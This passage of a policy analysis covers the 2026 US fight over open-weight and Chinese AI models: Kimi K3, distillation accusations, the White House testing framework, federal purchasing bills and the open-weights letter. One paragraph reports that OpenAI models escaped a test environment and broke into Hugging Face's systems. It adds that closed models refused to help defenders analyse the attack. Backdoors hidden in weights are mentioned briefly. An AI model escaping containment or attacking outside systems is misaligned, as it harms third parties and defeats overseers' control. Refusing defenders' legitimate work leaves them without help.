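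The episode split Trump's allies in the technology industry. Sacks wrote that a year earlier the president had chosen to win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* said that American laboratories now faced a speed limit that their Chinese rivals did not. Within three weeks, a Chinese rival drew attention to that difference.

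### Kimi K3 and the return of old proposals

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16. In early results from blind tests by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, building the part of a website that users see (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). It was also much cheaper. By the next day, Axios had run the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

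That headline went too far. Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in an announcement quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. On July 23 the British and American governments' testing institutes published a joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability, the subject of the June order, and rated it significantly below that of other frontier models. But K3 was close enough to the leading models, and cheap enough, to change the debate in Washington.

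Some officials had tried to limit Chinese models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas that the administration considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department would put several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence.
- The NSA and the White House cyber office would publish a warning about Chinese laboratories, to discourage companies from using their models.
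- American companies could host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for a breach.
- Commerce would use its powers over supply chains to write rules against Chinese open models.

Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, had since left the White House, the security hawks had become more vocal, and K3 gave them a new reason to try again. This account relies on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor Commerce responded to it, but it fits what officials said publicly over the following days.

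The effect of the first idea, an Entity List designation, is less clear. Axios reported that it would "effectively cut off U.S. access" to a laboratory's models. But the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, as ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* points out, and an American who downloads weights is receiving something. Financial sanctions could reach further because they can restrict dealings in both directions. A designation might still frighten American customers away, which may be enough for some of its supporters.

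Until Moonshot published the weights on July 27, Washington was arguing about the danger of a downloadable model that nobody could yet download.

### The distillation accusation

In a memo on April 23, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of exploiting American models (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). On July 22 he named one, writing on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier*, 2026).

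Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale, and that the platform switched between several methods of access to avoid detection. Quartz (2026) reports that in the same post he also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft", and that it could impose sanctions. He said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk. The next day he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies engaged in covert, industrial-scale distillation.

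Moonshot had already denied it on July 21, when one of its executives, Huang Zhenxin, credited K3's progress to the company's own design work. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's remarks "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and also argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to the translators' summary of its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry's two answers are compatible, but the second would be more useful to a company that had used distillation.

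Several AI researchers told CNN that too little time had passed between Fable 5's public release and K3's completion for distillation on the alleged scale, ComplexDiscovery reports. The June restriction strengthens their point, because Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for more than half of the five weeks before K3 appeared. The timing does not rule out distillation, however. A developer can add another model's answers late in training, and Moonshot could have distilled some of K3's skills from Fable 5 while developing the rest itself.

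Bessent's watermarks are weak evidence on their own. The internet contains a lot of text written by American models, and any developer that trains on it will pick up traces of those models. Account records from Anthropic would be much stronger evidence, because they could show who sent the questions and how many. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the day of Kratsios's post that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

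Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", and objected to doing it covertly, on an industrial scale, to take proprietary technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interprets this as a way to act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general. The distinction is clear enough when somebody uses fraudulent accounts, but it is less useful to a business that wants to download a model and cannot find out where its developer got the training data. Supporters of open models feared that officials would end up restricting models whose developers had distilled nothing.

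### The security case against Chinese models

The administration's case has three parts: theft, unfair competition and dependence.

Officials focused on theft. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his office regarded Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, and Kratsios said it undermined American research. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for years of research and enormous amounts of computing power, and they recover the money by charging for access. Officials reason that if a competitor can buy their models' answers for a small fraction of that cost and give away a similar model, the next American model becomes harder to finance.

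The complaint about competition builds on this. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, if the allegations are true, Chinese companies used American models to develop comparable ones at lower cost, then released subsidised versions in Western markets. This resembles an old complaint in trade policy about foreign producers who sell below cost until their competitors give up. The competition complaint is the least developed part of the case, because an efficient design can also lead to a low price, and K3's price alone is not enough to tell whether it is subsidised.

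China hawks worry most about American companies becoming dependent on Chinese AI. They fear that Beijing is using cheap models such as Kimi, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen to create that dependence, according to Reuters' reporting in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The models' developers answer to the Chinese government, which could order them to change or withhold their products. In July, Beijing was considering limiting foreign access to some of its leading companies' technology (Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026)).

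People who make this argument often treat several dangers as one. One danger is that Americans' data will end up in China, which can happen when they use a Chinese company's app but not when they run downloaded weights on servers that send nothing back. Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. Another is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into the weights. A downloaded copy would still contain it, so Republican Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, is right that using one's own servers does not remove every risk.

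Losing the supply is also a danger, but a limited one, because Beijing cannot take back weights that Americans already have. It could still keep the next version in China, and a company that had built its products around Kimi would then have to switch models or fall behind.

Bessent also said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but in July there were no detailed federal safety standards for American models.

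### Sacks and the startups object

Sacks saw the talk of a ban as an attempt by closed laboratories to get rid of cheaper competitors. On July 19 he wrote that the leading closed laboratories, by which he meant OpenAI and Anthropic, already had a duopoly in revenue from AI models and wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months leading laboratories or their allies suggested banning open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on July 27 that his company had never advocated a ban.

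An adviser to the president was now making the same charge of regulatory capture that supporters of open models had made in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic would profit from restrictions on Chinese models. That motive is a good reason to check their claims closely, but it isn't evidence about whether K3 contains a backdoor.

On July 22, the day of Kratsios's accusation, nearly 200 venture-backed startups organised as the Little Tech Association wrote to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Kratsios and other officials. They asked the administration not to cut off American access to Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few dominant American suppliers. They said they were already using these models, and that the American alternatives were either closed and expensive or open and weaker.

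Academic researchers had a similar worry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Investors argued for an American substitute. Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark wrote that nearly everyone in the AI economy except Anthropic and OpenAI had a reason to prefer an open foundation. In July there were few American options. Thinking Machines had just published its first model, and Reflection AI, valued at $25 billion, had not yet released one (Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players*).

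An embarrassing accident at OpenAI helped the objectors. On July 21 the company disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, leading American closed models refused to process the data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead.

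### How the July 24 letter gathered its signers

On July 24, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its signers asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Twenty-five companies and organisations initially signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

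The list of signatories roughly doubled within a day, and OpenAI and Google signed over that weekend. By Tuesday, July 28, there were 77 names, including AMD, Cisco, GitHub and SpaceX. Amazon signed later. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei responded on July 27 that he agreed with parts of the letter but wanted safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

OpenAI's signature was less of a reversal than it looked. Earlier that week, Axios had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI had already published gpt-oss, and its spokesperson had said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The letter also asked little of its signatories, who could oppose premature restrictions and still favour restrictions later, and did not have to promise to publish anything.

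Nvidia followed up on July 27 with the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models for cyber defence. Huang spent part of that week in Washington, where he met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick. He was the industry's best-connected advocate of open weights, and he did not share the hawks' reservations about where a good model came from. He told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", a remark quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board on November 12, and Nvidia appointed its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim successor.

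### The August framework leaves open models out

Officials met staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4 to go through the testing framework that Trump had ordered in June. The officials did not publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who were briefed, whose accounts first appeared that day in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

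According to those sources, the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. Officials did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. The framework excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it should be taken as restricting them after release.

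Officials may change this. They told companies at the meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the next day.

People disagreed about whom the exclusion would help. It spares developers of open models a month's delay and some intrusive questions. But some of them feared customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, and did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that the exclusion also applies to Chinese models, which worry Washington most.

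This last complaint sets too high a standard for the framework, which depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the American government. Moonshot has no such interest. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy called the framework the wrong tool for Kimi K3 and Qwen.

The exclusion has had little practical effect on American models so far. Ergo was about six months behind the best closed model in December, so it probably would not have counted as state of the art anyway. If an American company publishes a model at the frontier, the exclusion will matter a great deal, because the government will have no agreed opportunity to test the model before release.

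The secrecy annoyed people who agree on little else. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, accepted that the test itself might need to be classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Democratic Representative Lori Trahan complained that the White House had blocked publication of a framework that shapes access to the most advanced models. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act.

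Later in August, OSTP published a national security strategy for science and technology, which names 15 critical areas and lists 12 subfields under artificial intelligence and autonomy. According to *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (Stan, 2026), the 24-page document does not mention open weights. The strategy's lists are explicitly incomplete, but the omission is odd for an administration whose Action Plan had described open models as having "geostrategic value" thirteen months earlier.

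### Congress and federal purchasing

Members of Congress turned to restricting the government's own purchases, which is easier to justify than restricting the private market. They had some reason to, since Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

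On October 1, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act. Gottheimer had tried to remove DeepSeek from government devices in 2025. The bill would forbid federal agencies to use or buy AI models from "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. It would also cover software built on those models, so an American company could not sell the government a product that ran on Qwen.

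The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains a similar ban for the Defense Department. Section 1651 names ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The ban also covers "derivative models", meaning models substantially derived from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distilling, compressing or merging it. Neither measure had become law when Zhou reviewed them in mid-October in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

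The derivative clause would have the widest effect. Cursor, a popular American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and SpaceX has since bought Cursor's maker. A defence contractor that uses such a tool would need to know which model it was built on. Many companies would probably drop Chinese models altogether to avoid having to check, and Zhou expects this chilling effect among businesses that serve the government or work in regulated industries.

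Two Republican House committee chairmen, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security, opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. They wrote to Airbnb, to Cursor's maker and to the delivery company DoorDash, which routes some internal tasks through Kimi.

Other bills cover frontier models from any country. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsors, would put a civilian agency in charge of oversight. Members have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act as well. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president temporarily restrict dangerous models, including open-weight ones, but only with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional veto.

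### The November disclosure proposal

By November 20, American officials had not imposed Bessent's sanctions or taken any other punitive action against a Chinese AI company over distillation. Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). A government committee had approved adding DeepSeek, but officials held off as Washington weighed the risks to trade with China (Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026)).

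Companies had meanwhile begun defending themselves. In October, Anthropic announced technical barriers and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It said the barriers reduced the reasoning an outsider could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent. Sacks suggested that such defences made government intervention less urgent.

The administration did act on computing power, issuing rules in mid-November to restrict China's remote access to advanced American chips and servers (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rules do not restrict published models, but they address something close to Kratsios's complaint about the servers in Thailand.

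Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and OSTP had discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. The aim was to embarrass companies into avoiding the models, without a restriction that would anger either industry or Beijing. It was not clear whether the idea had much support or whether officials would turn it into a formal rule. Moolenaar welcomed it, and the Chinese embassy objected to politicising technology.

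In July, an unnamed source had told Axios to expect a "slower and more durable" process of purchasing rules, threats and public pressure on American users instead of a ban. Events have broadly matched that forecast so far.

A disclosure rule would have to specify how much use of a Chinese model counts. Airbnb knows it runs Qwen, but a law firm whose staff use a writing tool built on a fine-tuned Chinese model may not know. Disclosure would also be awkward for some companies, including Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency that broke the story and uses a substantially retrained version of Qwen. In October, the three most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were all Chinese. If disclosures showed that most large companies use Chinese models, the embarrassment might fade quickly.

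### What was in force by December

According to the latest reports on each measure, private American companies may still download, run and adapt Chinese models, and American developers may publish weights without federal permission.

| Measure | What it does, or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Sets up early government access to frontier models | In force; binds agencies, voluntary for developers |
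| August testing framework | Reviews closed frontier models before release; reportedly excludes open ones | Voluntary and unpublished |
| Export restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Required a licence for any foreign user | Lifted June 30 |
| Chip-access rules | Limit China's remote use of advanced American chips | Issued in November |
| Sanctions or Entity List action over distillation | Would penalise Chinese developers | Threatened; none by November 20 |
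| China FIREWALL Act | Would bar Chinese models from federal agencies | Introduced October 1; not law by mid-October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Would bar named companies' models and their derivatives from the Defense Department | Proposed; not law by mid-October |
| Disclosure of Chinese AI use | Would make companies announce it publicly | Discussed only |

### The coalitions

A company's source of income is a fairly good guide to its position on open weights, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* argues. Nvidia, AMD and Dell sell hardware, and demand for it grows when people run models themselves. Meta and Mistral publish weights. Venture firms have invested in startups that cannot afford the best closed models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and is the clearest public sceptic of open weights for frontier models.

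OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, because they sell closed models but signed the letter. Both also publish smaller open models, and they would have looked isolated alongside Anthropic if they had refused to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about regulation in general. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a safety bill that included independent testing every six months and civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without either.

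Positions in the dispute do not divide neatly by party. Gottheimer, a Democrat, and LaLota, a Republican, both want Chinese models out of federal agencies. Sacks, who advises Trump, and Venkatasubramanian, who advised Biden's White House, both oppose cutting Americans off from those models. The liberal Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute have both called the administration's handling of frontier models de facto licensing, though the Center wants Congress to replace it with a proper system of oversight and Thierer objects to the burden.

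The administration contains both camps. Security officials have pushed for limits on Chinese models since 2025, and opponents of regulation have blocked them each time. Kratsios and Bessent have tried to satisfy both sides by praising open models and condemning theft. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that this position is difficult because the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Until American companies publish models that are as good and as cheap, officials cannot discourage the Chinese ones without raising costs for the startups the administration says it wants to help.

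## The case for open release

The July 24 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights widen access to AI, lower prices through competition, give customers control over their own data and models, and make AI safer by letting outsiders examine it. The copy that Microsoft hosts now lists more than 250 companies and organisations as signatories. Scientists, human-rights activists and critics of large technology companies favour open release for other reasons, which the letter mentions briefly or omits.

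The signatories concede that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude only that prohibiting open release would be the wrong response, a position that many people who want safety testing could accept.

### Access and price

Few organisations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a frontier model. The rest can pay a closed provider for every request, or download a model and pay only for the computers that run it. The signatories argue that most everyday work doesn't need the strongest model. A business could run a small, cheap model for routine tasks and pay for a frontier model only for hard problems.

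Some startups are already replacing closed models with open ones. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, an essay for the Wilson Center, Frank cites Lindy, which sells an AI assistant and announced that it was replacing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash. A founder told him that open models had cut his personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing.

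Supporters also argue that open release lowers prices through competition. Only the developer of a closed model and its chosen partners can sell access to it, but any cloud company that accepts the licence can host an open one. Hosts then compete on price and speed, and closed developers have to consider that competition when they set their own prices. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), a policy paper from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites an estimate that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70 percent and saved consumers $25 billion that year.

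The $25 billion is a real saving only if open models would have done the work equally well, and customers seem to have doubted that. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the marketplace OpenRouter in which Andreessen Horowitz took part, found that models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. Open models handled large volumes of low-cost work, while customers kept paying OpenAI and Anthropic for important tasks. The comparison probably understates how much price matters, because the expensive models were also better. But that also means part of the $25 billion paid for higher quality.

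The quality gap has since narrowed. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla figures that put the gap at 3 percent on some measures. Usage of the most popular open-weight models nearly doubled in June 2026.

Running a model also costs money, even when its weights are free. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) concluded that the overall saving depends on the organisation, and that larger corporations can generally cover the overheads and still save a lot. This complicates the letter's appeal to farms and "main street businesses", most of which have no engineers to run a model. They are more likely to benefit indirectly, through cheaper products from companies that have such engineers. Özcan and colleagues point out that there are still few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy.

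### Control over data and models

A company that builds its business on a closed model depends on the provider's prices, rules and continued goodwill. The signatories say that open weights let a company keep its data in-house, test and adapt the model for its own needs, and hold on to what it has built. Dario Amodei, in his reply for Anthropic, agreed with them about access, customers' control and, "at least for some use cases", competition.

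In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 to comply with the Commerce Department's directive, and its customers lost the model for more than two weeks. A customer running a model from downloaded weights would have kept access. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), sees the shutdown as a preview of how governments could use access to closed models as leverage in trade disputes, according to HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

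Some uses require a model that runs locally. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) mentions vehicles and search-and-rescue drones, which cannot wait even a few tens of milliseconds for a distant server and must keep working when the connection fails. Local models also let lawyers and others who handle confidential material keep that material on their own machines.

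Businesses have less control with the largest models. Running Kimi K3 takes far more computing hardware than most businesses own, so they will rent the hardware from a cloud company and send their data there. They can still move to another host without changing models.

### Outside scrutiny and the comparison with software

The letter's safety argument is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that attackers can breach them too. If a country depends on a handful of closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many more people look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Amodei disputes this argument and thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

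The signatories borrow the argument from open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and much of the American military's work. Ramaswamy and Perault quote a programmers' maxim usually associated with Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They also cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 78 percent of business users said open source improves security.

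Anyone with a model's weights can test it and publish the failures without asking the developer, and others can repeat the tests on the same version. Companies can also build on each other's open models. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, Nvidia published a compressed version, and Hugging Face used Nvidia's version to investigate the July break-in, according to Brookings. Outsiders can also build their own harnesses, the software around a model that turns it into, say, a coding tool, whereas a closed provider will build only a limited number itself.

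The open-source approach works less well for reviewing the model itself. A programmer who suspects a flaw in Linux can read the code, find the faulty line and send in a correction, which the maintainers add to the version everyone uses. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. Reviewers may see a model misbehave without finding the cause, and a backdoor that responds only to one odd phrase could go undetected through extensive testing. Outsiders who improve a model by fine-tuning it usually end up with a separate copy, and developers have no routine way to combine thousands of these copies into one better model.

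Neither software maintainers nor developers of open models can force users to install a patch, and many companies run old software for years. But a company running vulnerable software is usually the one harmed by the flaw, so it has a reason to update. Someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install a version that refuses. The approach to security used for software therefore works much better for flaws that hurt the user than for abilities that can be used to hurt other people.

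Open-source software is also cheaper to start than a frontier model, which somebody has to pay to train first. Ramaswamy and Perault describe Home Assistant, which began as one programmer's small script for controlling his lights. Volunteers improved it, and by 2024 millions of people had installed it. Brookings cites Linux and Android as proof that open systems can support very profitable businesses, but acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect and that investors have put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

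### Research access

Scientists who study a closed model can usually only send it questions and examine the answers. With the weights, they can record the model's internal calculations, change some of them and see what happens. They can also keep using the same version for years, whatever the developer does with its own service. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Ramaswamy and Perault quote, calls open-source development important for the private sector "but vital to academia".

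Landay agrees but thinks the letter does not go far enough. He told Stanford HAI that people with only the weights can run a model but cannot find out how its developer made it or why it behaves as it does. For example, a researcher without the training data cannot study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions. He wants developers to release the code, the tools and either the training data or an account of it thorough enough to audit.

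Landay also points out that nearly every major advance in the design of modern AI, including the transformer that underlies today's language models, came from published research. This is a strong argument for openness, but it supports publishing papers and code more directly than publishing weights, since a laboratory could describe its methods in full without releasing the model. Today, laboratories more often release weights without fully describing their methods, which does less for science. Landay looks to universities to build fully open systems because they can work on longer timelines than companies and pursue questions that will never earn revenue.

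### Activists and journalists

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues for open release on behalf of dissidents, whom the letter doesn't mention, in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). He imagines an activist in Iran, India or Thailand who needs help overnight to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers. Her government can ask the company for them, or a spy or rogue employee can steal them. She can keep her questions from leaving her laptop by running an open-weight model on it.

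Closed services also generally require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which excludes billions of people. The company can close an account or leave a country, but it cannot remove a model that someone has already downloaded.

Gladstein has spent two years helping activists use AI. He describes software they built by instructing an AI assistant, including apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when a government cuts off the internet. His first-hand account, as an advocate, is better evidence that activists find AI useful than that they depend on open weights. He admits that models small enough for a phone are not yet strong enough to run the assistants activists need. A stronger open model usually needs a rented server, so the activist's questions again pass through someone else's computer. Running a model locally also doesn't protect activists if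 police seize their laptops.

Governments can download the same weights as activists. Gladstein answers that authoritarian states, especially China, already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so activists need it to fight back. He is right about China, which trains its own models, but his argument is weaker for a poorer dictatorship, which might otherwise have to buy AI from a company that could refuse to sell.

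### Control of AI by a few companies

OpenAI's founders wanted to spread AI widely so that no small group could control it. Many people outside the industry still make that argument. The think tank New America (2024) warned in comments to NTIA that closed models largely reflected the power that a few leading companies already had. Landay says this power lets a few firms decide who gets access, what it costs and whose values go into a tool that increasingly affects how people work and think.

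Even a well-intentioned AI company can change, because managers leave, investors want higher returns, and governments give orders. A platform that treats its users well while it is growing may exploit them once they cannot easily leave, and the longer they stay, the more of their history it holds. Published weights limit the damage because people can always fall back on the models they already have. For someone who expects AI to become as basic as electricity, that is a good reason to accept some risk from misuse.

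Publishing weights spreads control only over finished models. Training the next model still takes a company with enough chips and money, and that company can decide not to publish it. Kimi's users depend on Moonshot for the next version of Kimi, much as Claude's users depend on Anthropic. If "open" just means "downloadable", Landay says, the result is the "same concentration of power, different flag". Open weights reduce the power of the leading companies, but reducing it further would take public or university developers.

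### What the signatories stand to gain

Nvidia's stake in open models goes beyond selling chips to people who run their own. Jensen Huang, who says he coauthored the letter, announced six weeks later that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. The purchase would still give one chip company control of the site, which is in tension with a letter about distributing power. Gladstein writes that Huang has since returned to Nvidia after resigning in November.

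Startups backed by Andreessen Horowitz would pay less for AI if open models improved. Microsoft and other cloud companies rent out the machines that run the models. DoorDash and Uber buy AI and want it to be cheap. Amazon has interests on several sides because it sells cloud computing, publishes Ergo and is Anthropic's largest investor, as State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) notes.

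Closed-model companies have just as much at stake, because each good free model limits what they can charge for access. Anthropic has never published an open-weight model. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

### Regulatory capture

In July, David Sacks accused the closed laboratories of trying to eliminate their competition. His argument had several steps, some stronger than others.

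The case for open release begins with who would gain from restricting it. If the government made it illegal or impractical to publish a strong model, some people who would have downloaded it would pay for a closed one instead. The companies selling closed models could benefit without having invented the danger. The R Street Institute applies the old "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. In that theory, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the same bans. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

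The testing staff, lawyers and paperwork needed to comply with regulation are a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but a ten-person team may not be able to afford them. Developers of open models also face some duties they cannot meet however much they spend. Ramaswamy and Perault call rules of this kind "bans in disguise". One example would be a law requiring developers to revoke a licence, since open-source licences are irrevocable. Another was the provision in California's SB 1047 that developers take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it. Ben Brooks, then at Stability AI, compared this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act covered any model "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in the state, so a developer in Ohio could have come under the law because somebody in Brooklyn downloaded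 its weights.

These examples show that lawmakers can easily write duties that open developers cannot fulfil. They are weaker evidence that the rules would crush small companies. SB 1047 had a $100 million threshold, so it would have covered Meta long before it covered a startup. Startups would have suffered indirectly if Meta had stopped publishing models they could build on.

Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would also exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. The exemption would protect small developers only while their models stayed well behind the frontier. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, wrote that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. If a closed model fails the test, its developer can add filters and monitoring to its own service and try again, but the developer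 of an open model has fewer remedies and may have to keep the weights private.

The hardest step is showing that a rule results from capture. Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as regulation that is repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). It is not enough to show that a company would profit, or that a rule costs small firms more, which many rules do for innocent reasons.

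*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission, because the commission could be "of great use to the railroads". Writers have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission went on to do. A rule may also match an industry's wishes because the industry's interest happens to coincide with the public's.

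Good evidence that closed laboratories had captured the regulation of open models would include a laboratory's draft that officials adopted over their own experts' objections, or a costly requirement for open developers that did not reduce the danger. Investigators would also need reason to think officials would have chosen differently without the lobbying. An unnamed source's remark that laboratories keep suggesting bans is, at most, evidence of an attempt. The federal government has not restricted open weights, and its August testing framework reportedly puts the whole burden on closed models. In California, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of closed laboratories writing rules for their rivals.

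Accusations of regulatory capture also tend to come from the losing side. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents. Interest groups that did not get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured, even when she gave everyone the same definition of capture.

The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly about the opposite kind of capture, in which industry influence leads to weak regulation or none. On that view, a letter in which hundreds of companies ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" deserves the same suspicion as a closed lab's request for safety rules. The conditions that make capture likely, such as fast-moving technology and officials who know less than the companies they oversee, are present whichever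 side is lobbying.

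## The case for testing capable models before release

Someone can agree with most of the July 24 letter and still want the strongest models tested before release. People who hold this view would let developers publish the great majority of models freely. They would test the few most capable ones, open or closed, to find out whether the model could help somebody carry out a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether its developer can control it.

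Dario Amodei made the best-known statement of this position in a post that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, three days after the letter.

### Amodei's post of July 27

Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers and cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He also described two fears and argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would help with neither.

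He mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain military superiority or repress its own people. This risk doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

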